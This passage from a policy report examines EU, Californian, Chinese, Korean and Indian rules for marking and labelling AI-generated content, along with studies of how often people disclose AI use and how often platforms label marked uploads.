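Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, an AI provider must mark synthetic images, video, sound and text in a form that software can read, and must give people a way to detect the mark. A provider that does only one of these breaks the law, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission issued the guidelines on 20 July, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can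 settle what the Act means.

The Act requires the marking method to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. In practice, a detector should recognise the provider's output accurately, still do so after common edits and deliberate attacks, and work alongside other providers' tools. These requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take cost into account. The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a provider can't use its own lack of skill or money as an excuse, but it needn't use a technique that isn't yet on the market.

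Most AI pictures don't need a visible label. Article 50(5) requires people to get the information no later than their first exposure to the content, but for the provider's mark, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone decides to check an item and opens the detection tool. A teacher could therefore scroll past the picture of the flooded harbour without seeing any notice, and the company that generated it would still have complied.

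The mark doesn't have to record a full history of where the content came from and how it changed, and the Commission advises providers not to process information about the content's creator when marking it.

Standard editing is exempt from marking, as are changes that leave the substance of the original intact. The European Commission's examples include spellchecking, red-eye removal, colourising a black-and-white photograph and translating a text. Summaries and face swaps need a mark, as do pictures from which an object has been removed if the removal changes their meaning. Source code, very short text such as captions, and messages that only machines read do not need one. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

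Deciding whether removing a lamp post changes the meaning of a flood photograph takes judgement, and the company running the generator is badly placed to do it millions of times a day. Its safest course is probably to mark everything, which would put AI marks on many photographs that are genuine in every way that matters.

The marking duty in Article 50 covers AI systems but not the models inside them. A company that only publishes a model for others to build on has no obligation under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to build marking into the model. A company that turns the model into an image generator and offers it under its own name is covered, even if the software is free and open-source.

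### What the EU requires of users and platforms

A deployer, meaning someone who uses AI professionally, must declare any deepfake they make with a label that people can see or hear. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers need software to find it.

The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or altered image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission takes "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic flood in an invented harbour could therefore be a deepfake, even if nobody meant to deceive, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not one because it couldn't plausibly exist. A court might reject this broad reading, but without it a fabricated disaster in a made-up town might need no label.

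Makers of films, satire and other evidently creative works must still disclose deepfakes, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. If the illustrator's image of a harbour obviously looks like a painting, it may not be a deepfake.

For text, the labelling duty covers only AI-generated or altered material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission doesn't accept a superficial grammar check as a review. A newspaper that meets these conditions can publish AI-written articles without telling readers, although the generator's watermark should still be in the text unless editing has destroyed it.

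The largest gap is the Act's exemption for private individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who posts an AI-generated picture of an invented flood to thousands of strangers for fun has no duty to disclose, although an illustrator who earns a regular income from pictures does. The provider's mark may be the only sign of AI that the Act requires on the flood picture.

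So it's important that the mark survives, but the Act doesn't require platforms to preserve it. A site that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so it doesn't breach Article 50 if it strips the signed metadata from the harbour picture. The Commission "strongly" encourages such sites to keep the marks. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must also assess and reduce risks to society, and reading AI marks can help them do so.

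### How the deadline moved

The EU gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this extension to the AI Act as Article 111(4). The regulation took effect on 27 July, a week before Article 50 began to apply. The stated reason for the extension was to let companies adapt "without disrupting the market".

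The extension covered nothing else in Article 50. Deployers had to label deepfakes from 2 August, and a generator launched after that date had to mark its output from the start.

Nobody has to mark AI pictures made before 2 August, and older generators could lawfully keep producing unmarked pictures until December. Viewers will therefore keep seeing unmarked AI pictures for years, even if every company now complies. By contrast, an AI-written article from July needs a label if someone publishes it in September and no exception applies.

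### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act doesn't specify which marking techniques companies must use. The European Commission's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026, is much more specific. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with Article 50 whether or not they sign. Signatories can cite the code's measures as evidence of compliance, while the Commission expects other companies to show that their own methods are adequate. However, the Omnibus clarifies that following a code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

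For images, sound, video and text in document files, the code calls for two layers of marking. The first is metadata stating that AI generated or altered the content, which the company must sign digitally and, where possible, timestamp. IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA's technology fits this description, though the code doesn't name it. The second is an imperceptible watermark. The law firm Freshfields notes that the first draft also called for several layers but didn't define the details.

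The required metadata can be very simple. The code encourages companies to add the name of the system, the provider and the time of creation, but does not require them to. A researcher in fifty years would find those details far more useful than a bare statement that AI was involved.

Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only for texts longer than 200 tokens (very roughly 150 English words). Short texts are hard to mark reliably, according to the code, so companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, until the technology improves. This means an ordinary reader may have no way to check a suspicious article.

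For other media, companies must offer the public a free detection tool. They must delete uploaded files immediately after checking them, and users can ask for a signed copy of the result. Companies also promise not to sell tools for removing marks and, where technically feasible, to keep existing metadata when someone uploads a marked picture for editing.

Logging and fingerprinting are optional under the code, and neither is sufficient on its own. A company that keeps such records may log only outputs, must give users control over what it keeps, and must delete the records once they have served their purpose. The EU therefore allows a registry but makes it rather unattractive. Judging by Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests on pictures, this probably reduces detection slightly, but the gain in privacy seems worth it.

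The code includes a requirement similar to copyright deposit. If a company shuts down or withdraws its detector without replacing it, it must give the detector to the regulators so that they can still check old content. A watermark is useless once nobody can read it, so this may be one of the code's more valuable provisions.

### Who signed

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, so 56 organisations signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section. Adobe, Amazon and Midjourney weren't on the list, but they can comply with the law by other means.

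The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many small advertising agencies. They are a tiny fraction of the European organisations that use generative AI. The totals for providers and deployers are not directly comparable, because six large providers can commit to marking an enormous amount of content, whereas an advertising agency's commitment covers only its own.

### How other countries divide the work

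California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound, but text is exempt. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. This is considerably more than the EU's code requires. Providers must also offer a free detector and let users add a visible label.

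Assembly Bill 853, an amendment passed in October 2025, moved the start of these duties from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. It also requires large platforms, from 2027, to tell users when a file carries provenance data, and bars them from knowingly removing data that follows a widely adopted standard. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let people record where a picture came from. California thus regulates a step that the EU only encourages, and it covers authentic pictures as well as synthetic ones.

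China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, impose duties on the companies that generate AI content, the users who publish it and the platforms that carry it. Companies must record in the file's metadata that the content is AI-generated, along with their own name or code and a content number. They must also add a visible or audible label when the content could mislead the public. Users must declare AI content when they publish it. Platforms must check the metadata and label a post as AI-generated if they find a mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected if they only detect traces of AI. With three labels instead of one, viewers can see how strong the evidence is.

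A Chinese user can ask for a copy without the visible label, after accepting responsibility for labelling it. The company must then log who received the copy and keep that log for at least six months. This log is the closest any of these laws comes to registration. It records the user's identity, which providers should leave out under the EU's guidelines.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer generative AI to indicate that its output comes from AI. When the output is hard to tell from reality, people must be able to recognise the indication clearly. The duty doesn't apply to people who only use the tools.

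India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic pictures, sound or video must label the results prominently and embed lasting metadata where feasible. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and label synthetic content. In principle, the check can catch uploaders who answer dishonestly.

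The table classifies the main duties.

| | Automatic marking | Self-declaration | Duties on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generators | Professional users, for deepfakes and some public-interest texts | None under the AI Act, only encouragement to preserve marks |
| California | Providers with over a million monthly users | None, though users can choose to add a label | Preserve and display provenance data from 2027 |
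| China | Companies that generate content | Anyone publishing AI content | Check for marks and label posts |
| South Korea | Businesses offering generative AI | None | None under the AI Basic Act |
| India | Services offering creation tools | Uploaders to large social media platforms | Check declarations and label posts |

None of these laws requires people to register individual works. California and China require an identifier in each file, which a company could use to look up a stored record, but neither law sets up a public register.

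### Fines and enforcement

In the EU, a provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller firms. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. South Korea's fines go up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. An Indian platform that ignores its duties risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users post, which could cost it far more than a fixed fine.

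The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for enforcing the EU's rules against the largest companies. The AI Office supervises AI built into very large platforms, and it supervises generators when the same corporate group makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It can demand information, inspect companies' offices, and charge a company that defies its orders up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. National authorities supervise most other providers and deployers, and anyone can submit a complaint to these authorities.

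Regulators have had very little time to use these powers. As of 5 December 2026, the EU's marking duty had applied to generators launched before August for three days. South Korea's government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which runs until January 2027. China's internet regulator started earlier, with a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI that covered missing labels before the new measures took effect.

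Providers should be much easier to police than users. An inspector can generate a thousand pictures with a company's tool, run them through its detector and count the failures. To catch an advertising agency that hasn't labelled a deepfake, the inspector has to come across the advertisement and suspect it. If the generator marked the deepfake and the mark survived, the provider's detector can confirm the suspicion, so enforcing users' duty to label deepfakes depends partly on automatic marking.

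## How often do people declare AI use when it is left to them?

It is too early to know how many people comply with the new duties to declare AI use in the EU, China and India. But the US Copyright Office, scientific journals and video platforms have been asking for declarations since about 2023, and researchers have compared some of these declarations with estimates of actual AI use.

### What the copyright register shows

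The US Copyright Office's register is the closest modern equivalent of the old ones. Since March 2023, applicants have had to disclose AI-generated material in a work if it is more than minimal, and exclude it from their claim. Perlmutter (2026), the Register of Copyrights, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with AI material excluded in this way.

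At its fiscal 2025 pace, the Office would have registered about 1.3 million claims over that period, so roughly one in 190 disclosed AI material. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of those works contained AI material that the applicant should have disclosed. It would be about half if 1% of the works did, and less than 3% if 20% did. Some of the works are older than generative AI, and an author who used ChatGPT only to fix spelling has nothing to disclose. Neither total includes works that applicants say were made entirely by AI, because the Office refuses to register them.

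An applicant who excludes the AI-generated parts gets a narrower claim. But a court can disregard a registration if the owner knowingly gave false information, so someone who expects to sue has a much stronger reason to disclose than someone who just wants a certificate.

### Newspapers

To estimate how often people declare AI use, researchers need independent evidence of who used it. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues used Pangram, a program that estimates from the writing whether AI produced a text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, a little over half as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven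 (3.5%) disclosed AI use.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but detection errors probably don't explain the result. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about two of the 200 flagged articles would be false alarms. GPTZero, a rival detector, confirmed only 78% of Pangram's flags in a separate sample. Even if the other 22% were mistakes, the disclosure rate would still be under 5%.

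Of these 200 newspapers, 186 had published no AI policy, 12 allowed AI and two banned it. Some owners do disclose AI use in routine material, as Advance Publications does in its weather reports.

A reporter can also publish AI text without knowing it. Pangram classified an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* as human-written except for one quotation, which looked AI-generated and probably already was when the reporter received it. The reporter could honestly have declared that no AI was used.

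### Scientific journals

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI writing in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. They could search the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (0.1%) of these disclosed AI help with writing in their methods or acknowledgements. Disclosure was becoming more common, but they estimated that in early 2025 there was still only one disclosing paper for every 40 with signs of AI.

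The policies seem to have had little effect. AI writing grew about equally fast in journals with and without them. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers came from journals with policies, which is close to those journals' share of the total, so authors may have been no more likely to disclose when a journal told them to. This evidence is weak because only 76 papers disclosed AI use and some of the policies may have been very new. A few journals also collect the declaration in a cover letter or submission form, where readers never see it.

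Astronomers disclose AI use about as rarely. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) counts telltale words in 207,111 papers. Over half of the recent papers have a trace of AI, but only 0.81% of all 2025 papers disclose using it, or about one for every 66 with a trace. The estimate depends on how often astronomers would use those words today if chatbots didn't exist. Nobody can observe that, so the study gives results under three assumptions. The disclosures may also be incomplete, since the journal editor who writes as telescoper finds in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026) that authors who declare AI use also understate it.

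The evidence from medicine is less reliable. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published from January 2022 to March 2025. It flagged 195, and the authors of six of those (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. But the detector missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed using AI, and it flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles before AI tools became popular. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 70 of the 195 flags were wrong and the disclosure rate was nearer 5%.

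These figures don't show how many authors broke a rule. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require authors to disclose AI use for revising or editing a text but not for checking grammar. A chatbot that polishes someone's English may leave the same words as one that wrote the whole paper, and the author may think there was nothing to declare. But Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reports that figure for papers published in December 2025, and it seems unlikely that nearly all of those authors only checked their grammar.

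Asking every author directly may help a little. The publisher BMJ Group began requiring submitting authors to disclose AI use in April 2024, according to *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues. Their later report, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts. Earlier studies had suggested that 28% to 76% of researchers use AI. If the same percentage of these manuscripts involved AI, between one in 13 and one in five authors who used it disclosed it. The true disclosure rate could be higher, because researchers who use AI may not use it on every manuscript.

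### Fields where authors declare more

Mathematicians declare AI use far more often, and the change is very recent. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share rose to that level from 4% in April 2026. (Preprints are papers that authors post online before a journal has reviewed them.) For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 preprints posted in two fields during one week of September. Authors declared AI use in 61 of them (40%), including 53 where they had used it for the mathematics itself. Six papers stated that the authors had used no AI, and the other 85 didn't mention it.

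De Bie asked every paper's authors for a statement, and several promised to add one. Springer, a large publisher, plans to require such statements by the end of the year, but most of these mathematicians weren't waiting for that. They may feel they have less to lose than medical researchers, because other mathematicians can check a proof whoever found it. We can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 85 papers without a statement involved AI.

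Computer scientists declare AI use even more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found statements about AI use in 64% of 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. Neither conference strictly enforced its policy. ICLR encouraged authors to put the statement in a separate section, while EMNLP let them put it in the text or on a checklist. The separate section may have raised ICLR's rate by reminding authors to write something, but the conferences also differ in field and date, and only the ICLR figure includes rejected papers.

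These statements are often less informative than the percentages suggest. Nearly all of the ICLR statements (96.5%) mention using AI to edit the paper, and only 2.1% mention using it to generate data. Yet the 109 computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought that generating data needed disclosure more than any other task, and that editing rarely needed it. The gap must be partly because editing is so common, but editing is also the easiest use to admit.

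Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. According to the statement, AI only improved the language and had no part in the ideas or experiments. Pangram flagged the statement itself as AI-generated.

### Creators' labels on TikTok and YouTube

Video creators have a button for declaring AI use. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a master's thesis (Kuipers, 2025), examines how well they use it. Kuipers collected 12,315 TikTok videos and YouTube Shorts with hashtags such as #ai and #aiart, then checked 308 from each platform against that platform's rules. On TikTok, 151 of the 225 videos that needed a label had one (67%). On YouTube, 49 of 78 did (63%).

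By design, half of the videos in each sample were labelled, which distorts these rates. Adjusting for how common labels were in the full collection gives about 54% for TikTok and 65% for YouTube. The YouTube figure may overstate how often creators declare AI use, because YouTube doesn't reveal whether the creator or the platform added a label. On TikTok, creators had added nearly all the labels.

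Both rates are probably well above the average for AI videos, because someone who tags a video #ai has already told viewers that it was made with AI. Even so, nearly half of the TikTok videos that needed a label didn't have one. These creators weren't hiding their use of AI, so many must have forgotten the label, not known the rule or thought the hashtag was enough. One of the eight creators who appeared on both platforms labelled almost every YouTube Short and almost no TikToks.

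The labels also tended to be on the wrong videos. Of the 154 labelled Shorts in the sample, 105 didn't need a label, nearly always because they were clearly unrealistic, and YouTube doesn't require labels on such content. Another 29 Shorts needed a label but didn't have one. The unlabelled videos on the two platforms included realistic scenes of people who don't exist and altered footage of real events. Viewers might need a label to tell that these were made or altered with AI.

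### Do the incentives predict the rates?

The table lists the main results. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some researchers could only measure declarations as a share of all works, including those that didn't involve AI.

| Setting | Rule | Declared | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright register (Perlmutter) | Required, and a court can disregard a dishonest registration | About 0.5% | All registrations (estimated) |
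| American newspapers (Russell and colleagues) | Usually no public rule | 3.5% | Articles flagged as AI |
| Leading journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | Usually required | About 2.5% | Papers with signs of AI |
| BMJ Group journals (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Required at submission | 5.7% | All manuscripts |
| Mathematics preprints (De Bie) | Mostly custom | 40% | All preprints in two fields |
| ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Separate section encouraged | 64% | All submissions |
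| TikTok (Kuipers) | Required by the platform | About 54% | AI-tagged videos that needed a label |
| YouTube Shorts (Kuipers) | Required by the platform | About 65% | AI-tagged videos that needed a label |

Whether a rule requires disclosure predicts very little about how often people declare AI use. Mathematicians posting preprints declared it about seven times as often as authors submitting to BMJ journals, where disclosure was mandatory. Some of that gap may come from the difference in dates, since mathematicians also rarely declared AI use as recently as April 2026.

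Whether people declare AI use seems to depend more on what they stand to lose by doing so. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. In another, 76% said it was extremely important to know whether AI wrote what they were reading. Newspapers therefore have a strong reason to hide what readers want to know. Matsubara describes medical authors' fear that reviewers will mark down a well-written manuscript if it comes with an AI statement. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that admitting to AI translation can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker. On TikTok, by contrast, videos that creators had labelled got slightly more views than unlabelled ones, so labelling doesn't obviously reduce a creator's audience.

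The effect of a serious penalty is harder to judge, because none of these schemes regularly applies one. American copyright owners renewed only about a quarter of their registered books, even though failing to renew meant losing the copyright, but many of those books were no longer worth protecting. An author who hides AI use today risks much less, since a journal can rarely prove it.

None of the schemes rewards people for declaring AI use either. Copyright registration comes closest, but it rewards owners for filing a claim, and the benefits are the same whether or not the work contains AI material.

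### Proving that work is genuine

People have more to gain from proving that their work is authentic than from declaring AI use, but so far few pictures on news sites carry such proof. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the most recent crawl of these pictures, on 1 July 2026, found Content Credentials on only 15 of 6,845 (0.22%).

Even that figure overstates how often people voluntarily sign genuine photographs. OpenAI's tools had signed six of the 15 pictures automatically. IPTC had signed four, which were on its own website. Adobe and Canva, which make design software, had signed the other five. No camera maker or newspaper had signed any. Photographers may have signed more pictures, because websites often strip the signature data, but a reader of these sites would almost never have received it.

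This is a problem for the idea that good incentives alone will make people prove authenticity voluntarily. A photographer benefits from a signature only if viewers notice it and trust the picture more. At 0.22%, few viewers have a reason to look for a signature, so few publishers have a reason to preserve it. Copyright registration didn't have this problem, because its legal rewards didn't depend on anyone checking the register.

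The Authors Guild offers writers a simpler kind of proof. They can certify that a person wrote a book, print a "Human Authored" logo on it and list it in a public database. Shoppers can see the logo without any software, so the writer is more likely to be rewarded for it. But the Guild relies largely on the writer's word, and a writer who secretly used AI would benefit from the logo at least as much as an honest one. As with the old copyright registers, a book's absence from the database doesn't reveal much, because its writer may not have wanted the logo or may never have heard of it.

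## How much AI output is marked, and does the mark reach the viewer?

Automatic marking depends on several companies rather than on the user's honesty. Suppose the picture of the flooded harbour is posted on Instagram. A viewer will learn that AI made it only if the generator marked the picture, the mark survived until the upload, and Instagram's software found the mark and displayed a label.

Researchers and journalists have tested every step, though usually with small samples and often before the EU's marking duty began in August 2026.

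### Do generators mark their output?

In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2026) tested 50 image generators found through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They made at least two pictures with each generator, one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused to depict Trump, they asked instead for a photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They then searched the files for metadata and for any watermark with a public detector, and read each company's documentation.

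The study found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 generators (38%). Five of these marked only some of their pictures, so 14 (28%) marked all of them. Twelve generators wrote metadata and eight added a watermark; Google's Gemini did both. The other eleven that wrote metadata had no watermark, so a screenshot would remove their only machine-readable mark.

Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, but only 11 of the other 40 generators did. Many of those 40 were small apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies supply a watermark with their models, but an app developer can switch it off by disabling a line of code.

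The study's figure for visible labels on deepfakes differs between versions, though the results are the same. The abstract of an earlier version, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), gave 8%, which matches the four generators that always added a visible label. The published version gives 18%, which also includes five generators that let users choose whether to add the label or dropped it for paying customers. The lower figure seems more useful here, because a label that users can switch off is closer to self-declaration than to automatic marking.

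The 38% is a share of generators, not pictures, so an obscure phone app counts as much as ChatGPT. The share of pictures with a mark was probably higher, since most of the biggest companies added one. The researchers could also have missed watermarks that only the generator's own company can detect.

Popular generators now mark most of what they make. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) created 17 pictures and videos with ten well-known tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark. The test took place on 21 September 2026, ten weeks before the EU's grace period for existing generators ended. It left out the small apps that did worst in the 50-generator study, so it doesn't show how much those apps have improved.

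Neither study tested text. Anthropic marks the output of Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026, wherever the user lives, but United Nations University reports that the company's announcement left out older models. Whether a reply from the same chatbot carries a mark could therefore depend on which model wrote it.

### What happens to the mark after the download

Taking a screenshot removes signed metadata. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file also remove it. Platforms strip metadata to save space and to protect privacy, since it can reveal where someone took a photograph.

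For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms, several of them owned by companies on C2PA's steering committee. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that they had to click to open. A single video can't give a reliable rate for any platform, but the same failure on all eight is unlikely to be chance.

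Platforms were still stripping metadata a year later. When Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues downloaded their September posts, most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise files from the companies that used them. This is consistent with watermarking. TikTok also wrote its own AI labels into the files as new signed metadata, so a copy saved from TikTok still showed the platform had labelled it.

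A platform can strip the metadata and still display a label, because it can read the original file's metadata before deleting it. But if someone saves the harbour picture from Instagram and posts it on X, X receives a file with no metadata and has to rely on the watermark, if there is one.

Watermarks can also become undetectable when an image is edited. In July 2026 Reuters tested a preview of Meta's detector on 40 pictures from Meta's new image generator. GDN Online reports that the detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta said that its watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping could destroy it. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo, who had not tested the tool, told Reuters that resizing, heavy compression and editing can also weaken such marks, depending on their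 design. The sample was small, but people often crop pictures, and the result is far worse than the near-perfect scores that Google reported for SynthID in its own tests.

### How often platforms label AI uploads

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran the first large test of labelling in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55% of images. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The companies that responded didn't dispute the findings.

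Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator found that the result depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

The September test is the most direct since the EU's duties began. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted their 17 files from new, empty accounts, waited 24 hours and checked for labels the platform had added by itself. They found labels on 36 of 59 uploads (61%). The table compares the two most recent tests.

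| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | – | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram's rise from worst (14%) to best (82%) looks like a real change, because chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large difference. The smaller differences could easily be chance. The September test used at most one picture and one video per tool, all showing a person walking down a street, and it included seven tools that Indicator hadn't tested in March.

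Some of the failures came from missing marks, but most didn't. Without Luma's two files, which had no machine-readable mark, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. So even when the generator had done its job and nobody had touched the file since, about a third of uploads got no label. (YouTube did label Luma's video, perhaps because it also uses an internal detection system that doesn't need a mark.)

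### Labels on other people's posts

A file that goes straight from the generator to the platform is an easy case. To see what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They found the posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with a few AI terms. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 for visible signs of AI or other manipulation.

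Platforms had labeled only 33% of the posts that the researchers classed as deepfakes. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The low rate reflects more than failed AI marking, because the researchers also counted realistic computer graphics and video-game footage, which no AI generator would have marked, and the sample included posts from as far back as 2023. But the sample leaves out fakes that people couldn't spot, so nobody knows how often platforms label the most convincing ones.

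Platforms now do more of the labelling themselves than they did in 2025. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an investigation by the research group AI Forensics, examined top search results on TikTok and Instagram in June of that year. On TikTok, 58% of the AI content in the first collection and 41% in the second had no label. On Instagram, only three of 13 AI posts were labelled. Creators had added nearly all the TikTok labels, and the investigation found only one added by the platform. On TikTok, 17% of videos that mixed AI with real footage had a label, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI, although viewers may find the mixed ones harder to recognise as AI.

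Advertising seems to be worse. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study in which Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, checked Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. The company flagged one in 11 files as containing AI media, and only two of the flagged files disclosed it. Resemble AI benefits commercially from alarming results, and some of its flags may be wrong. Even if half were wrong, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%.

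Music listeners have had similar trouble. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, December 2026) describes a report that found no AI labels on well-known AI acts, including Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, on Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer, Tidal and YouTube. These acts are famous enough that a streaming service could have labelled them by hand, without detection technology.

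### Why platforms miss marked content

Many failures happen because the generator writes one format and the platform reads another. IPTC, which maintains the vocabulary that Meta, OpenAI and Google use to mark pictures as AI-made, traced several of the gaps in Indicator's March test to this mismatch. Meta put the mark in ordinary metadata. OpenAI and Google put it in signed Content Credentials, but used different versions of the C2PA standard.

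LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not ordinary metadata, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked both formats, but its software couldn't handle Google's more complex version, so it recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. Each platform recognised content from two of the three generators, which probably explains why both scored 67%. Instagram appeared to read only ordinary metadata at the time.

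These gaps should be easy to close. IPTC recommends that every generator write the statement in both formats. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and that only a lack of will is stopping them.

The September results show that the gaps remain. Gemini was the only tool whose files got a label on all four platforms. X labelled both of OpenAI's files but neither of the files from CapCut, an editing app with the same owner as TikTok. TikTok did the opposite. YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although it had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026), YouTube's new detection system was supposed to read both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. The missed video could be a glitch, but without a label viewers can't tell it from a genuine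 recording.

Platforms also tend to check for the marks that are easiest to lose. Most platforms that explain their methods rely on metadata and on signals from their own AI tools, so a reposted picture can have a working watermark that the platform doesn't check for.

Sometimes a platform reads the mark but doesn't show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms used C2PA data internally without displaying it. Instagram and YouTube still put some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted a picture with Content Credentials on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed a credentials icon automatically. The label they illustrate for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok is one that the user chose to add, so it is a self-declaration rather than an automatic mark.

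Platforms could label more content by using classifiers, software that guesses from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. Pinterest already does this, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). But a classifier can wrongly label a real photograph as AI-made, and only two of the platforms in that study, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal against such mistakes. If platforms instead read more of the existing marks, they would label more content with much less risk to people who don't use AI.

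PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported in 2025 that camera makers were waiting for news publishers to adopt Content Credentials, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support them. Samsung's new phones added the credentials only to pictures with AI edits.

### Can viewers check for themselves?

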